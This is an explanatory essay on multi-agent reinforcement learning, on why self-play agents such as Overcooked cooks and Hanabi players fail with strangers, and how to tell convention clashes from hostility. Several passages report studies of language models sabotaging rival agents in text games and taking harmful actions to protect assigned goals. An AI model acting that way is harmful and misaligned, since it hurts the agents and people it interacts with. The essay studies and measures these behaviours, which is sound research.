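# Hostility to Outsiders and Failure to Coordinate with Strangers in Trained AI Agents

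## Two explanations for failing with strangers

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Programs that learn together often work well with each other but badly with outsiders, whether people or programs from other laboratories. They may fail with outsiders because they are hostile, meaning that they act to make outsiders do worse, or because they have learned habits that only work with partners who have matching habits.

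The two explanations can be hard to tell apart by watching. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, and each serving earns both cooks 20 points. Some of the artificial cooks trained only with copies of themselves. They scored very well with those copies and much less well with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such a cook usually acted as if traffic ran in one direction, so it walked into a human coming the other way and kept colliding until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the cook had only ever used the top one, so it stood waiting for the human to deliver a soup from that pot while the human filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues offer these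 as informal observations, not measurements, though they saw much the same with simulated and real people.

People do take that kind of collision personally. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had 36 participants play the kitchen game with four artificial partners and write down what they thought of each. One participant complained that a partner "still do stuffs against me". Another described the same partner as "Blocking my path and wouldn't back down". A third wrote of a different agent that kept getting in the way, "I think he loves me and likes to block in my way." Unlike the cooks in the 2019 study, these agents had practised with a varied set of partners, but their designers had also built them to cooperate. The participants supplied the motives themselves, and one saw opposition in much the same behaviour that another, perhaps joking, saw as affection.

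A hostile cook stands in the corridor to slow you down, while a convention-bound cook stands there because its partners always went round the other way. The second cook is like a driver who endangers others, without meaning any harm, by keeping to the left in a country that drives on the right.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each action it could take next, given what it has observed and done so far. As the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually written J. This procedure doesn't require the agent to have any attitude, good or bad, toward its partner. If the agent comes to act against someone, that behavior must have increased its reward during training or be a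 side effect of something that did.

Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it. Suppose a training run A produces two cooks, A₁ and A₂. Self-play optimizes only their joint score, J(A₁, A₂), so A₁ adapts to A₂, including its timing and preferred route around the kitchen. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) calls this overfitting to the training partner, meaning that the agent has learned that partner too closely for its skill to carry over to others.

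To see how much of the score depends on that fit, researchers train a second pair, B₁ and B₂, in a separate run and swap the partners. The cross-play score is the average of J(A₁, B₂) and J(B₁, A₂). *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) calls this a cheap stand-in for tests with people, because if two runs of the same method cannot work together, neither is likely to manage with a human. Such tests try to measure zero-shot coordination, the ability to coordinate with a new partner without any prior practice together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the strict version of the problem, in which the designers of the two agents may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on what the agents will do in a particular game.

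The agents usually lose a convention in the swap. A convention is a regularity that settles a coordination problem with several workable answers and keeps itself going once people follow it. Left-hand traffic is an example, because each driver has good reason to keep left only as long as the others do. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) applies it to trained agents.

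### What the game pays for

The kitchen is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward, so if a soup never reaches the counter, both cooks miss out on 20 points. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, and in them the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When several fishers share a lake, for example, each does better by catching more, but all lose if the stock collapses.

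Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker that never practised with humans. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why the lack of practice with outsiders does so little damage in these games. In the zero-sum tree, the agent assumes that its opponent will play perfectly and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent assumes that its partner will play perfectly and heads for the branch worth 8. If the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst result available. The agent makes the same assumption in both trees, but a stranger's mistake harms it only in the common-payoff tree.

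The cook and the human share a reward, so the cook also loses every point the human loses in the blocked corridor. The same was true with its partner throughout training. Plain self-play in a common-payoff game therefore gives an agent nothing to gain from harming a partner. It also includes no outsiders, so the agent has no occasion to learn to treat them differently. This is a good reason to doubt that Carroll's cooks are hostile. Other agents that fail in common-payoff games could still be hostile, because a designer can always add another objective to the training.

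Clashing conventions do not explain every failure that involves no hostility. Gessler and colleagues tested the trained cooks from the 2019 study in the simplest kitchen. When a human put plates down on several counters, the cooks stood still in a corner or repeatedly picked up the same onion and put it back. A cook that freezes in a corner may not be following any convention; it is in a situation it never encountered in training. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in this kitchen game to such unfamiliar situations, and little of it to clashing conventions. The two often occur together, because a partner with different habits leads an agent into unfamiliar situations.

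### Who counts as an outsider

The word "outsider" covers three relations that are easily confused. An outsider may be an unfamiliar partner, someone the agent did not train with, like the human in the kitchen. It may also be a member of another labelled group, as when an experimenter tells some agents they are red and others they are blue, or an opponent, whose reward conflicts with the agent's own under the rules of the game.

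Any of these can hold without the others. A chess program in self-play trains entirely against a familiar opponent, a copy of itself. Two copies of one language model can differ only in whether they are labeled red or blue. The human in the kitchen is a stranger to the cook, but belongs to no rival team and shares every point.

Evidence about one relation is therefore weak evidence about another. Blocking an opponent's run at goal is a normal part of football, so it doesn't show that an agent would obstruct a new teammate. Similarly, an agent that does badly with a new teammate may still treat red and blue alike. Hostility is roughly a tendency to make someone's outcome worse because they are an outsider, and anyone who alleges it has to specify which of the three relations they mean.

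### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures of cooperation by what the agents are after. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same clear objective and still cannot fit their behaviour together to achieve it. Conflict happens when agents with differing objectives fail to cooperate. (Their third category, collusion, is for agents that cooperate when nobody wants them to.)

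Two agents have the same objective only if they rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Agents that each want a prize only one can win don't meet this condition, because their interests are opposed even though their wishes are symmetric. Two humans rarely meet it, since even players on one team care who scores. Designers can make artificial agents meet it by assigning them the same reward.

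Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a small driving experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before the fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 afterwards. Each had learned a workable convention, but the two conventions conflicted. Because the experimenters introduced this conflict on purpose, the result gives an idea of how much harm such a clash can do, but not of how often to expect one.

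The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves room to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. The report cites GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

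Convention-bound failure in a common-payoff game is a plain case of miscoordination, but hostility corresponds much less closely to conflict. Conflict can occur without hostility, as when a fleet empties a lake because each boat wants more fish. It can even arise from clashing conventions. Hammond and colleagues point out that there may be several reasonable ways to split a resource, and that two parties who each apply a different one will make incompatible demands. An agent can also be hostile to another that nominally has the same reward, because of some quirk or addition in its training. Knowing the type of game therefore narrows down what the agents stood to gain, but does not establish which fault a given agent has.

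### Different faults, different repairs

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. If an agent fails because it knows only its own habits, it needs wider experience or a shared convention, and its reward can stay the same. Carroll and colleagues got better results with real people by training a cook alongside a model of human play. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that trained only in self-play, across a wide range of environments, and then cooperated with new partners, including humans. This is fairly strong evidence that some of these failures are unrelated to the agent's goals. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments.

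However, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that agents trained with more diverse partners often still fail to coordinate well with unseen ones. The other approach is to give the agents something in common. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) wrote down general principles of coordination and gave the same text to every language-model agent, which improved their joint results in a range of small games.

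None of this would fix hostility. If training rewards an agent for the losses of others, more partners just give it more practice at causing them, so what training rewards has to change. Hammond and colleagues suggest that selecting agents by their performance relative to others, so that one agent's loss becomes another's gain, could breed traits such as "spitefulness towards out-groups", as evolution may have done in humans. They propose changing the training process, or the human data that goes into it, to reduce such dispositions. Rewarding the cook in the corridor for its partner's success would change nothing, because that is already all it is rewarded for.

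Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to hope that miscoordination will go away as agents become more capable, since better agents should communicate and reason about each other better, but they warn that greater capability may make conflict worse. The results of Hayler and colleagues cast some doubt on the hope about miscoordination. In one of their games, a player can either send a free signal whose meaning nobody has agreed on or pay to show the partner the answer, which is the safe choice with a stranger. The small model Qwen3-14B reliably showed the answer, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, sent the same signal whatever it had seen. The pattern is mixed among newer models. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

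## What counts as hostility toward an outsider

Under a stricter definition than the one used so far, an agent is hostile to outsiders if it tends to leave them worse off than if it had done nothing, this behaviour depends on their being outsiders, and the behaviour persists when it brings the agent no other gain. The earlier definition was, roughly, making someone's outcome worse because they are an outsider. It doesn't specify what the outcome must be worse than, and it would include a burglar who robs strangers only because his friends own nothing worth stealing. If any of the three conditions were dropped, the stricter definition would include agents that few people would call hostile, or whose hostility has nothing to do with outsiders.

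### Worse off than if the agent had done nothing

Without a baseline, an agent that helps its friends and ignores everyone else would count as hostile. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts an event as harm only if it causes an outcome worse than a baseline, which it calls the default. It illustrates this with an example from philosophy, retold with Batman and Robin, in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. On the common view that you harm people whenever they would have been better off had you acted otherwise, Batman has harmed Robin, which seems wrong. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so his default is to have none, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them.

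Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, attach the default to the agent's action instead. Harm is then the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, and it is zero if they would have been no better off:

harm = max(0, outcome under the default action − actual outcome)

The formula applies to each case separately, and averaging across cases can hide harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills some people who would have recovered without it, about one in ten of all patients treated. Similarly, an agent could raise the average score of the strangers it meets and still harm some of them.

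For an agent in a game, the obvious default is the do-nothing baseline, which is the result the other party would get if the agent stayed inactive. An experimenter can measure it by running the game with the agent frozen. A frozen cook still takes up a square of the kitchen, though, so the experimenter has to decide where the cook stands. If it stands in the only corridor, the baseline is already poor. The baseline can also mislead when other agents are present. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, Bob ends up no worse off than if Alice had done nothing, yet Alice has plainly robbed him. To count this correctly as harm, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed while they change Alice's.

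### Because they are an outsider

Some agents might harm everyone they meet. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this generalized spite and distinguishes it from spite towards a particular group. An agent with generalized spite would treat its training partners as badly as it treated strangers, so this trait could not explain why agents do well with their training partners but badly with strangers.

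To count as hostility toward an outsider, an agent's behaviour must depend on the other party being an outsider. A difference in results is not enough. The cook in the ring-shaped kitchen sets off in the same direction whoever is there, and its training partner gets a better result only because that partner expects this. A proper test changes who the other party is and keeps the rest of the situation fixed. This is easy with labelled groups, since the experimenter can swap "red" for "blue" and change nothing else.

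Hostility toward unfamiliar partners is harder to test for because they have no label. The agent can recognise a stranger only by its actions, which also change what the agent should do next. The strongest evidence of hostility is therefore a reaction to a sign that makes no difference to the task. A handshake, an early action an agent uses to test whether its partner comes from the same training run, can provide such a sign.

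Agents can also treat outsiders differently without caring how outsiders fare. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019), a thousand simulated individuals with arbitrary group tags play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperating means giving up 1 point so that a neighbour gains 3. Each individual estimates from experience how likely a neighbour is to cooperate if the individual cooperates (p) and if it doesn't (q). It acts purely out of self-interest, cooperating only when its expected payoff from doing so, 3p − 1, is greater than its expected payoff from not doing so, 3q.

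When individuals keep a separate estimate for each neighbour, they cooperate about 84% of the time, whatever the tags. Montrey and Shultz then make them keep one shared estimate for all members of the other group, since people tend to find outsiders harder to tell apart. A single refusal by an outsider then counts against the outsider's whole group. Members of that group are punished for refusals they didn't make and retaliate, and cooperation survives only within groups. Refusing in this game just means giving nothing, which leaves the neighbour exactly where inactivity would and saves the refuser a point, though an observer could easily take the result for hostility.

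### With nothing else to gain

Harm done for gain should not count as hostility, because that would make every thief hostile to their victims and every chess program hostile to its opponents. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes an automated system that builds text games to draw out a chosen behaviour. One such behaviour is sabotage, which the paper defines as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective, for example by blocking it or withholding resources. Five language models attempted sabotage in 43.1% of episodes. However, the models had instructions to "play to win the game", and the system tries to discard scenarios in which ordinary play already wins. The figure is therefore some evidence of how readily these models will harm a rival for an advantage, but very little evidence of what they would do with nothing to gain.

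The word "other" in "no other gain" is needed because a designer can train an agent by rewarding it for the outsider's loss. Such an agent gains nothing from the harm except that reward, and it should count as hostile. A zero-sum game cannot reveal this hostility, because harming the opponent always benefits the agent there, so the test needs a game where harming the opponent brings no benefit. Macé and colleagues, like Hammond and colleagues, worry about selecting agents by relative performance. A useful test would check whether an agent selected that way still harms others when only its own absolute score counts.

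The same reasoning applies to punishment. An agent that fines a cheat so that the cheat behaves next time is acting for a later gain. Deterrence doesn't explain a fine in the last round, when there is no next time. Macé and colleagues would call an agent vengeful if it values such retaliation for its own sake. Even a vengeful agent isn't hostile to outsiders if it fines cheats from its own group just as heavily.

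Training can leave excessive punishments in place. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any breach forever. Nobody breaches, so nobody ever carries out the threat, and nothing in training pushes them to soften it. The first agent punished might be a stranger who follows a different norm and doesn't know they have broken one. That would look like hostility to strangers, although a familiar partner who did the same thing would have been punished the same way.

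### What the choice of options can reveal

A small model shows why the available options matter. Suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other party's payoff. It puts some value on the other party doing well if w is positive, is indifferent if w is zero, and puts value on the other party doing badly if w is negative. The agent can do nothing, give up a little of its own payoff to help, take something for itself, or give up some of its own payoff to do harm. The last three columns give the total it would be maximising.

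| Option | Own payoff, other's payoff | w = 0.5 | w = 0 | w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | −1, +4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Take | +2, −3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Harm | −1, −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The indifferent agent takes, because 2 is the best it can get. This leaves the other party 3 points below the do-nothing baseline. The agent with w = −0.5 also takes, as does every agent with w between −3 and about 0.43, including some that give the other's payoff a fair amount of positive weight. So we can't infer from taking alone that an agent wishes to harm the other party.

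Without the "take" option, the agent with w = 0.5 still helps and the indifferent agent does nothing. The harmful option is worth −1 − 4w, which is above zero only when w is below −0.25, so only an agent with a clearly negative weight will accept a loss to hurt someone. An experimenter can therefore check the no-gain condition by removing the profitable option. Studies of language models use related allocation tasks. *neuralFOMO* (2025), for example, uses them to look for envy.

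### Favouritism can produce the same gap

Favouritism means giving more help to one's own group than to outsiders. A model of it needs to give the agent one weight for its own group and another for outsiders, much as *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* models people as having separate preferences about the two. Two agents can be compared in a setting where "take" is not an available action.

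The favouring agent has a weight of 0.5 for its own group, whose members get 4 points, and 0 for outsiders, who get 0. The hostile agent has a weight of 0 for its own group, whose members get 0, and −0.5 for outsiders, who get −4. The gap between the groups is 4 points in both cases, but only the hostile agent has harmed anyone. An experimenter who reports only the gap leaves out how far the outsiders' score is from zero, which is what distinguishes the two agents.

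The gap between how an agent treats its own group and how it treats outsiders is an even worse measure of hostility if "take" is an option again. The favouring agent still helps its own group but now takes from outsiders, so its gap grows to 7 points. The hostile agent takes from both groups, so its gap disappears. Ranking the agents by this gap would now make the favouring agent look more hostile than the hostile one.

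### A game that separates helping from harming

Psychologists studying people also had trouble telling whether someone who makes sacrifices in a conflict between groups wants to help their own side or hurt the other, because the sacrifice usually does both. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game to separate the two motives, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game. In the older intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each member of two groups could keep their money or pay into a between-group pool, which benefited their own group and harmed the other. The new game added a within-group pool, which costs the contributor the same amount and benefits their group equally but has no effect on the other group.

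In an example with two groups of three, a token is worth 2 points to a player who keeps it. A token put into either pool instead gives 1 point to each member of the contributor's group, so the contributor loses 1 point and the group as a whole gains 1. The between-group pool also takes 1 point from each of the three outsiders. Both pools benefit the contributor's group equally, so choosing the between-group pool over the other only harms the outsiders and widens the difference between the groups.

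In the older game, contributions to the between-group pool were about 30%. They fell to about 6% when the within-group pool was available, even though players contributed more overall, according to the summary in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015). Most of what had looked like aggression seems to have come from people who wanted to help their group and had no harmless way to do it.

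The groups in that experiment were artificial, and people may have had little reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, each deciding what to do with €40. 23% chose the pool that harmed the other group, and 56% chose the one that didn't. It made no difference whether the other group supported a bitter rival or the same club, so rivalry was apparently not why some fans chose to harm the other group.

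Rivalry did matter when Weisel and Böhm changed the between-group pool so that it helped the other group, at no extra cost to the contributor. Facing a bitter rival, 60% of fans kept the benefit within their own group. The pattern was similar among 1,550 students who supported German political parties, and strongest when the other group supported the far-right NPD. Of the students who contributed anything when facing NPD supporters, about half chose to harm them when that was an option, and 85% declined to help them when help was free. So the low rate of harm in 2008 does not hold for every pair of groups, and a study that looks only for active harm can miss a good deal of ill will.

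### The objection that a policy has no intentions

"Hostile" is a word for people and perhaps animals. One might object that nothing in a trained policy could mean anyone harm.

The definition concerns what the agent does under specified conditions, and an experimenter can vary those conditions without settling whether the agent has a mind. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly treats a model's preference for a harmful course over refusal as the probability that it favours the harmful course given a certain prompt. The harm there serves a goal that someone has assigned to the model, so it would fail the no-gain condition. The paper also avoids averaging over different ways of eliciting the preference, because the answer may depend on the method. The same precaution makes sense for claims about hostility, because a tendency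 that appears under one wording of the instructions and vanishes under another is weak.

Even if an agent must expect its actions to do harm to count as hostile, its behaviour can provide some evidence of that expectation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent's outward behaviour limits how much harm it can expect from a decision, compared with a default, so the expected harm can be estimated but not determined exactly.

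Training history also helps distinguish sabotage from a failure to coordinate. Sabotage here means an action selected because it worsens the result of an interaction or another agent's prospects. Suppose two cooks both block the corridor when a stranger arrives. Training rewarded one for low scores with strangers, while the other never learned to give way. If the experimenter widens the corridor, the first cook will probably find another way to obstruct the stranger, such as hoarding the plates, while the second will probably stop being a problem. Both predictions follow from what training selected for and require no assumptions about the cooks' subjective experience.

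Training can produce tendencies that nobody rewarded. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models choices between tasks and made them carry out the ones they chose. The models had stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and the training objectives did not explain many of these dispositions. Macé and colleagues list ways spite could emerge without anyone intending it, such as imitation of people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. An agent with a harmless reward could therefore still be hostile, and only tests of its behaviour would show it.

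The objection has some force against the connotations of "hostile". A naval mine that spares ships with a friendly transponder meets all three conditions, but nobody thinks it hates the other ships. Calling an agent hostile in this sense predicts how it will treat outsiders and gives no grounds for blame. It is also a weaker claim than calling the agent spiteful, since Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences.

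### An agent that stops working

The hardest case for the definition is an agent that works normally until it recognises a stranger and then stops. Its behaviour depends on the partner being an outsider, and in a common-payoff game it gains nothing by stopping. But if it stays out of the way, the stranger gets what they would have got with an inactive partner, so they are not below the do-nothing baseline. Under the definition, the agent is refusing to help but is not hostile.

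That verdict is harder to accept if the stranger was entitled to the help. Richens and colleagues change the golf story so that Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs. In that version, she harms him by not handing them over. Beckers and colleagues similarly make Robin a caddy who is used to receiving new clubs every season. A cook supplied to someone as a kitchen assistant is more like the clerk than like Batman in the original story, so one could reasonably treat the cook's normal work as the default and count stopping as harm.

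If this were the general rule, any failure to cooperate would count as harm, including the failure of a cook that doesn't know what to do. It therefore seems better to keep the do-nothing baseline for deciding whether an agent is hostile, and to describe this agent as one that refuses to work with strangers. That refusal is a fault in its own right, and a clash of conventions doesn't explain it. If the agent stops halfway through a job, after the stranger has started to rely on it, the stranger may do worse than if the agent had done nothing from the start, and so fall below the baseline.

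If a soup earns each cook 20 points and the agent gives the stranger's points a weight of w, as in the earlier example, making the soup is worth 20 + 20w to the agent and stopping is worth 0. An agent that knows how to make the soup with this partner would choose to stop only if w were below −1, so that the stranger's loss mattered more to it than its own gain. That would be a strange preference. A more ordinary explanation is that the agent doesn't know how to carry on, like the cooks that Gessler and colleagues saw freeze in a corner when someone had moved the plates. An experimenter could check by giving the idle agent an easy way to make things worse for the stranger, such as throwing away a finished soup. An agent with a weight below −1 would do it, while one that just didn't know how to carry on would have no reason to.

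## How self-play produces conventions that strangers cannot follow

David Lewis set out his account of convention in a book of 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. It starts from cases like this one. Two people want to have dinner together, at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They don't mind which, as long as they both turn up at the same place. If they face this choice every week and always go to Luigi's, going to Luigi's may be a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition in full. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it is common knowledge among them that:

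- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that one.

The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, since Fabio's would have done just as well. The condition before it means that people who share a convention want each other to follow it.

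Trained agents don't fit Lewis's definition exactly, because it requires common knowledge: everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It would be odd to say that an artificial cook has such knowledge. But some philosophers think the definition is too demanding even for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with similar effort. This looser notion suits trained agents well. Their accident is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run.

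### Ten levers

The simplest example of self-play producing a convention comes from a game that Hu and colleagues devised. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9, but the players score only if both choose the same lever.

A player's expected reward from a lever is the lever's payoff times the probability that the partner pulls it. Suppose two copies of an agent start out choosing almost at random, and one happens to be slightly more likely to pull lever 4. Lever 4 is now the best choice for the other copy, which begins to pull it more often, and that makes it a better choice for the first copy too. Soon they both pull lever 4 every time and collect the full point. Another training run, with a different seed, might settle on lever 7 in the same way. Agents from the two runs will then score nothing together,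 however often they play. Two independent runs settle on the same lever about one time in nine, so the average score between strangers is about 0.11.

The players would do much better with the 0.9 lever. If they share no names or positions for the levers, it is the only one each can pick out and expect the other to pick out too. Hu and colleagues point out that agents trained by self-play for the best team score would never choose it, because it earns a tenth of a point less with a familiar partner. In their experiment with 30 seeds, the self-play agents earned 1 point in training and failed completely with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the method Hu and colleagues propose chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 in both settings.

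The 0.9 lever isn't the best choice with every stranger, though. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent preparing to meet ordinary self-play agents should choose at random among the one-point levers, since none of those partners will pull the 0.9 lever. If the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q, and otherwise picks a one-point lever at random, the 0.9 lever scores 0.9q on average and any one-point lever scores (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 11%, so a designer needs only modest confidence that the stranger's designer also planned for strangers.

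### From a good solution to a private code

Larger games have many more equivalent solutions. In the card game Hanabi, a team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game.

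Nothing in the rules depends on which colour is which, so there are 120 ways to reassign the five colours that leave the game unchanged. If a team does well by using red hints to mean "play this card", another team can do equally well by using blue ones. The self-play objective is

π* = arg max J(π₁, π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies of the two partners and J is their expected joint score. All the recoloured versions of a policy have the same J. The objective therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them, and random starting values and early luck decide which one a run ends up with.

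Each partner then adapts to whatever the other has started doing, and a hint comes to mean whatever the partner reliably does in response. One agent trained by Hu and colleagues used a hint of the fifth colour to get its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. If these two agents played together, the hint could lead the second to play the wrong card and lose the team a life.

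Strangers also lead an agent into situations that training never covered. J weights each situation by how often the two partners reach it. Two agents that always pull lever 4 never see a mismatch, so what they would do after one has no effect on J. Their networks would still produce an action after a mismatch, but nothing in training has made that action sensible. This may be why the cooks froze when someone rearranged the plates.

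As in the kitchen game, no part of this process rewards an agent for harming anyone. Two agents that do equally well with their own partners earn the same reward, even if one would work well with strangers and the other would fail with them.

### Training against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues changed the objective so that an agent could no longer rely on arbitrary choices. They called the new method Other-Play:

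π* = arg max E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after one such relabelling, and E is the average over all of them. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine one-point levers. An agent that always pulls lever 4 meets a partner whose "lever 4" could be any of the nine, so it scores 1/9 on average. The shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so two agents that both pull it still score 0.9, and training converges on that choice. In Hanabi, each agent sees the colours in its own random permutation, redrawn for every game, so agents gain nothing by giving "red" a private meaning.

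Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, starting from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game at the time. They also tried an existing variant that trains the agent to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each of four methods, they trained 12 models, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair of models play 10,000 games.

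| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain agents lost about nine-tenths of their score when they changed partners. Other-Play recovered much of that loss and barely harmed play with familiar partners, which is strong evidence that arbitrary colour codes were a large part of the problem. They weren't the whole problem, because the prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't address colour symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they can infer about a card. Other-Play also doesn't prevent private codes that treat all colours alike. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code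 that still works when the colours are shuffled.

Twenty members of a board-game club played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agents from one program can coordinate quite well with each other and still be poor partners for people.

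Runs of one program may also agree with each other more than programs written by different teams would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* for Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and kept 11 versions whose agents were competent with their own partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This suggests that small coding choices make little difference in this setting, but one team wrote all 11 versions, and teams working from scratch might differ in ways that this team did not think to vary.

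### When Other-Play has more than one answer

Hu and colleagues proved that Other-Play is the best rule for designers who can agree on a learning method but share no labels for the game. The proof assumes that the objective has a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several, and that these can be incompatible with one another.

One example is a game with two unlabeled levers and two rounds. In each round, the two players get 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Without labels to guide them, they have a 50% chance of matching in the first round. If they match, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Each plan earns 0.5 points on average, because half the time it secures a point in the second round and everything else averages out to zero.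 The two plans score equally under Other-Play, and in the experiments, agents from different runs learned different plans. If an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they lose a point in the second round whenever they matched in the first, so they average −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared rule for breaking such ties restores the best possible result. They find this unsatisfactory because adopting the same arbitrary rule in advance is the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or seeds, and admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. They also suspect that unresolved ties, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why SAD with Other-Play still lost more than 8 points with separately trained partners.

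### Learning what other solutions look like

Other-Play needs a designer to list the game's symmetries beforehand. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had the agents discover relabellings themselves, from a broader class. An expected return symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal policy of a certain kind into another optimal one, even if the relabelled game differs from the original. For instance, two ways of cooperating might pass through different states and still earn the same total reward. Ordinary Other-Play ignores this swap because it isn't a symmetry of the game, but two training runs could easily settle on different ways of cooperating.

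This definition requires optimal policies to try every action occasionally and better actions more often. Without that requirement, a relabelling could preserve the score but scramble the agent's behaviour in situations that good play never reaches. A stranger is likely to lead the agent into those situations.

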